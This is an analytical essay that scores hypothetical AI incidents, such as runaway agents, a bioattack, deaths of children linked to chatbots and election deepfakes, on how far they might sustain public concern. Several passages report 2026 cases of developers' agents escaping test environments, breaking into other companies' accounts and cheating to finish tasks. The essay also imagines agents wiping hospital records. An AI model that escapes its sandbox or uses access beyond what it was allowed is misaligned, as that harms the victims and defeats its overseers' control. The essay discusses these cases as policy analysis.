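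| Signal value | Looks like an ordinary failure | Points to one product or use, or people disagree about what it means | Suggests that worse could follow elsewhere |
| Aftermath | Over within weeks | Up to about a year of regular news | Years of trials or inquiries, or a run of further incidents |
| Organised demand | No group is ready | A group is ready, but its demand is only partly about AI | A group is ready with a specific demand about AI |

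The scores assume an American audience because most of the polling is American. Other countries can react differently to the same event. Americans soon lost interest after CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. But *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, presented the incident as an urgent reason for the two countries to work together.

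| Kind of incident | Harm | Attribution | Victims | Signal | Aftermath | Demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own agents, wide damage | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Continuing series of children's deaths linked to chatbots | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Cyberattack that stops power, hospitals or payments for days | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
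| Robot or vehicle failure that kills many | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Developer's own agents, little damage | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Fabricated video that changes an election | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Military targeting error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Financial crash driven by AI trading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

### A developer's own agents cause wide damage

Suppose a company is testing AI agents that escape the test environment and, while pursuing some task, wipe records at hospitals, banks and small businesses in several countries. Restoring most of the records takes two weeks.

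- **Visible harm, 2.** Patients and customers would notice at once that appointments and payments had stopped.
- **Attribution, 2.** No criminal would have ordered the attack, so people would have little except the AI and its maker to blame. This assumes that the developer admits what happened. Hugging Face used another AI model to analyse the July break-in, and still didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI discovered that its own agents were.
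- **Victims, 1.** Many ordinary people would lose something, but few would become known by name unless patients died. An agent that deleted patients' records would affect people directly, though mostly as an inconvenience.
- **Signal value, 2.** Agents from several developers have already broken into other organisations' systems, so people would have good reason to expect more. Some experts would resist this conclusion. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent in July had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. But an agent that wrecks hospital records while following instructions is hardly more comforting.
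- **Aftermath, 2.** Even the July break-in kept producing news. Within about a week, OpenAI said that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, and another company, Modal Labs, said that the agent had accessed its systems too, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, later published a 91-page investigation, and the subject "roared back to life", as Platformer put it. Wide damage would add years of lawsuits.
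- **Organised demand, 2.** Nonprofits are already suing to stop the development of more advanced models. In an October poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most American voters wanted new regulations. Opponents of data centres might join the campaign, since 72% of people in a poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) didn't want one in their community.

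### Someone uses AI in a biological attack

Suppose a small group without expert training uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, releases it in a city and kills 200 people.

- **Visible harm, 2.** Hospitals would fill with people who had the same unusual illness.
- **Attribution, 1.** The attackers would get most of the blame, and the developer could say that they might have found the same information in textbooks. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's point that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". It would therefore be hard to say which questions the chatbot should have refused to answer.
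- **Victims, 2.** The dead would be people who had done nothing riskier than catch a train.
- **Signal value, 2.** The danger would be invisible, anybody could fall ill, and other people could try the same thing with similar chatbots. There would also be earlier reports to recall. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).
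- **Aftermath, 2.** Investigations of such attacks can be very slow. The FBI took almost seven years to identify the man it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001.
- **Organised demand, 1.** Biosecurity specialists would ask for compulsory checks on orders for custom-made DNA. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in this screening, and notes that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily, without any law requiring it. But rules for laboratories and DNA suppliers are only partly about AI, and the same specialists got little from Congress after COVID-19.

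A much larger attack might do less to sustain concern about AI. If it started a pandemic, governments would concentrate on treatment and relief, and people might spend more time arguing about vaccines than about AI.

### Reasons for the other scores

**Children's deaths linked to chatbots.** Each death happens in private, and the public usually learns of it months later (harm 1). Companies dispute claims that their chatbots caused particular suicides (attribution 1). Parents can easily imagine the victim as their own child (victims 2). The deaths suggest that companion chatbots can be dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about AI in banks or armies (signal 1). Lawsuits keep producing hearings and internal documents for years (aftermath 2). Bereaved parents and their lawyers can ask for specific laws, and have already won some (demand 2).

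**A cyberattack that stops essential services.** Everyone affected would notice several days without power or card payments (harm 2). Officials have mostly treated AI-assisted hacking as ordinary hacking done faster, but reporters would ask about AI because Geoffrey Hinton has predicted an AI "Chernobyl" (attribution 1). Millions of people would suffer, but investigators might never establish whether the attack killed any hospital patients (victims 1). The attackers could do it again, particularly if the police had not caught them (signal 2). Power would return within days, and the investigation would then have little to report (aftermath 1). Security agencies would demand better-protected networks, which has little to do with how companies develop AI (demand 1).

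**A robot or vehicle failure that kills many people.** If a whole fleet of driverless cars failed at once, it could kill dozens of people in public (harm 2). With nobody at the wheel, few people would doubt that the machine was at fault (attribution 2). The victims would be ordinary passengers and pedestrians, but most people have never ridden in a driverless car and can decide not to (victims 1). So far people have taken crashes mainly as a sign of one company's failings (signal 1). Families might sue for years, as they did after the 737 MAX crashes, but coverage of earlier self-driving deaths subsided within a year (aftermath 1). Road-safety groups and drivers' unions could call for a ban on driverless vehicles, but that would not affect other AI (demand 1).

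**Low-damage incidents caused by a developer's own agents.** The break-ins of 2026 caused no known injuries (harm 0). The developers admitted what their agents had done (attribution 2). The agents had broken into technology companies and government agencies, and few people feel sorry for such victims (victims 0). Many AI researchers were alarmed, while other observers found the low damage reassuring (signal 1). Disclosures continued from July to October (aftermath 2). Campaigners and some of the companies' own employees had proposals ready (demand 2).

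**A fabricated video that changes an election.** Voters could watch the video, but nobody could see which votes it had changed (harm 1). Experts could probably show that it was fake but not that it had decided the result. The same problem arose after a fake recording of a candidate spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election (attribution 1). The losing side's supporters would feel robbed, while the winners' supporters would have a strong motive to doubt that the video had changed the result (victims 1). Fake images are already familiar, so people would disagree about whether this video meant that worse was coming (signal 1). Court challenges and later elections would keep reviving the subject (aftermath 2). The losing party would be very well organised but would mostly want the result overturned (demand 1).

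**A military targeting error.** A missile that hits the wrong building leaves bodies and wreckage that reporters can photograph (harm 2). A human usually approves the strike. After missiles hit the school in Minab, AI was only one of several suspected causes (attribution 1). The dead are mostly foreigners, whom the attacking country's public finds easier to overlook (victims 0). People may conclude that their armed forces are careless without changing their view of AI (signal 1). A military can delay its findings or never publish them (aftermath 1). Campaigners have long wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but such a treaty might not cover software that only recommends targets (demand 1).

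**A financial crash driven by AI trading.** People would lose savings and jobs over months, and there would be little to film (harm 1). Crashes have many causes, and American prosecutors took almost five years to charge a London trader with contributing to the 2010 "flash crash" (attribution 1). Nearly everybody would lose something, but few would become known as victims (victims 1). Crashes are familiar, though an unusually fast one might make people suspicious of automated trading (signal 1). A recession would be in the news for years, but most of the stories would soon stop mentioning AI (aftermath 1). No well-known campaign asks for limits on AI trading (demand 0).

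### What if the weakest feature decides?

Adding up the scores may be misleading because it lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. For example, sympathetic victims won't make people afraid of AI if nobody thinks an AI was responsible. A weakest-link rule instead ranks each kind of incident by its lowest score. If two kinds share the same lowest score, the one with that score on fewer criteria ranks higher, and any remaining tie goes to the higher total.

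| Kind of incident | Place by total | Lowest score | Place by weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own agents, wide damage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological attack | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Children's deaths | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 4= | 1 | 4= |
| Robot or vehicle failure | 4= | 1 | 4= |
| Fabricated video | 6= | 1 | 6 |
| Military targeting error | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Financial crash | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Own agents, little damage | 6= | 0 | 9 |

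The main change is that agents causing little damage fall from joint sixth to last, so military errors and financial crashes each move up one place. The top five keep their places, mostly because none of them scores 0 on anything, so the one with the fewest 1s always has the highest total.

The break-ins of 2026 are a small test of the two rules. They scored well on attribution, aftermath and demand but barely affected the polls, which fits the weakest-link rule better than the additive one. They did alarm people who work on AI, who may have cared less about the lack of sympathetic victims. The additive rule might therefore describe that group better, while the weakest-link rule describes the general public, but one set of incidents can't establish that.

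The runaway agents' first place also depends on what they damage. If they damaged only companies' networks, their score for victims would be 0 and their total would fall to 10, level with a biological attack. Their weakest-link rank would fall from first to sixth.

The criteria have deeper problems too. They come from the same few cases anyone would use to test them, so they are bound to fit those cases fairly well. They also overlap, because an organised group often creates the lawsuits that count as an aftermath. And they leave out at least two things that mattered in the past: whether people had already made up their minds, and whether the danger lasted. School shootings would score highly on harm, victims, aftermath and demand, but support for stricter gun laws fell back each time, probably because most Americans already had a settled view. COVID-19 did enormous visible harm, but its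 salience collapsed once the danger receded. An AI incident could likewise score highly and still fade if views of AI had hardened along party lines, or if the developer convincingly fixed the fault.

### Objections to relying on a catastrophe

Many people who work on AI risk find it callous to hope for a disaster, and some also think it would be a bad strategy.

Frightened governments may seek power instead of safety, as Congress arguably did with the Patriot Act. After an AI disaster, a government might take over the leading projects and continue them in secret, or decide to spend far more on such a powerful technology. It might also fix only the most obvious part of the problem. A law passed after a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent could require stronger passwords and better backups but do nothing about agents that ignore their developers' wishes.

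A warning shot could also speed up an arms race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) as a game in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster of size D would hurt all the players. If a company's system and its rival's are equally likely to cause that disaster, holding back doesn't protect the company, so a larger D gives it no reason to slow down. If the company thinks its own system is safer, a larger D gives it a reason to hurry. Suppose it believes the chance of disaster is 10% if it wins and 30% if its rival does. Winning then reduces its expected loss by 0.2 × D, so a warning shot that makes it think D is ten times larger also makes this benefit ten times larger.

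In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the incentives, such as by making developers liable for damage. This still leaves room for hope, because most campaigners want a warning shot to bring about that change, and rival governments have managed it before, when they agreed to a nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis.

People could react less to a severe AI incident if they are already used to hearing about smaller ones. NASA's managers got used to foam hitting the space shuttle, and the public could get used to news of AI agents breaking into computers, or tire of warnings about them. Americans who use AI often still seem worried about it. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. But using a chatbot every day is different from hearing about a break-in every week, and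 nobody has measured how such frequent news affects people's concern.

The most serious objection is that the first severe event may come too late for governments to respond effectively. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because advanced chips have spread too widely, algorithms have kept improving, or somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. Since it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives, Barnett recommends acting early to keep the option of restraint open, which he thinks would be a relatively small burden now. If he is right, a disaster could keep the public worried for years, but governments might have few ways left to respond.

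Severe events may also come soon. The 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, so many of these might be expensive failures that kill few people.

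Bhardwaj hopes that AI companies will regulate themselves before a large accident, and offers the nuclear industry as a model. But American nuclear companies set up their inspection institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island.
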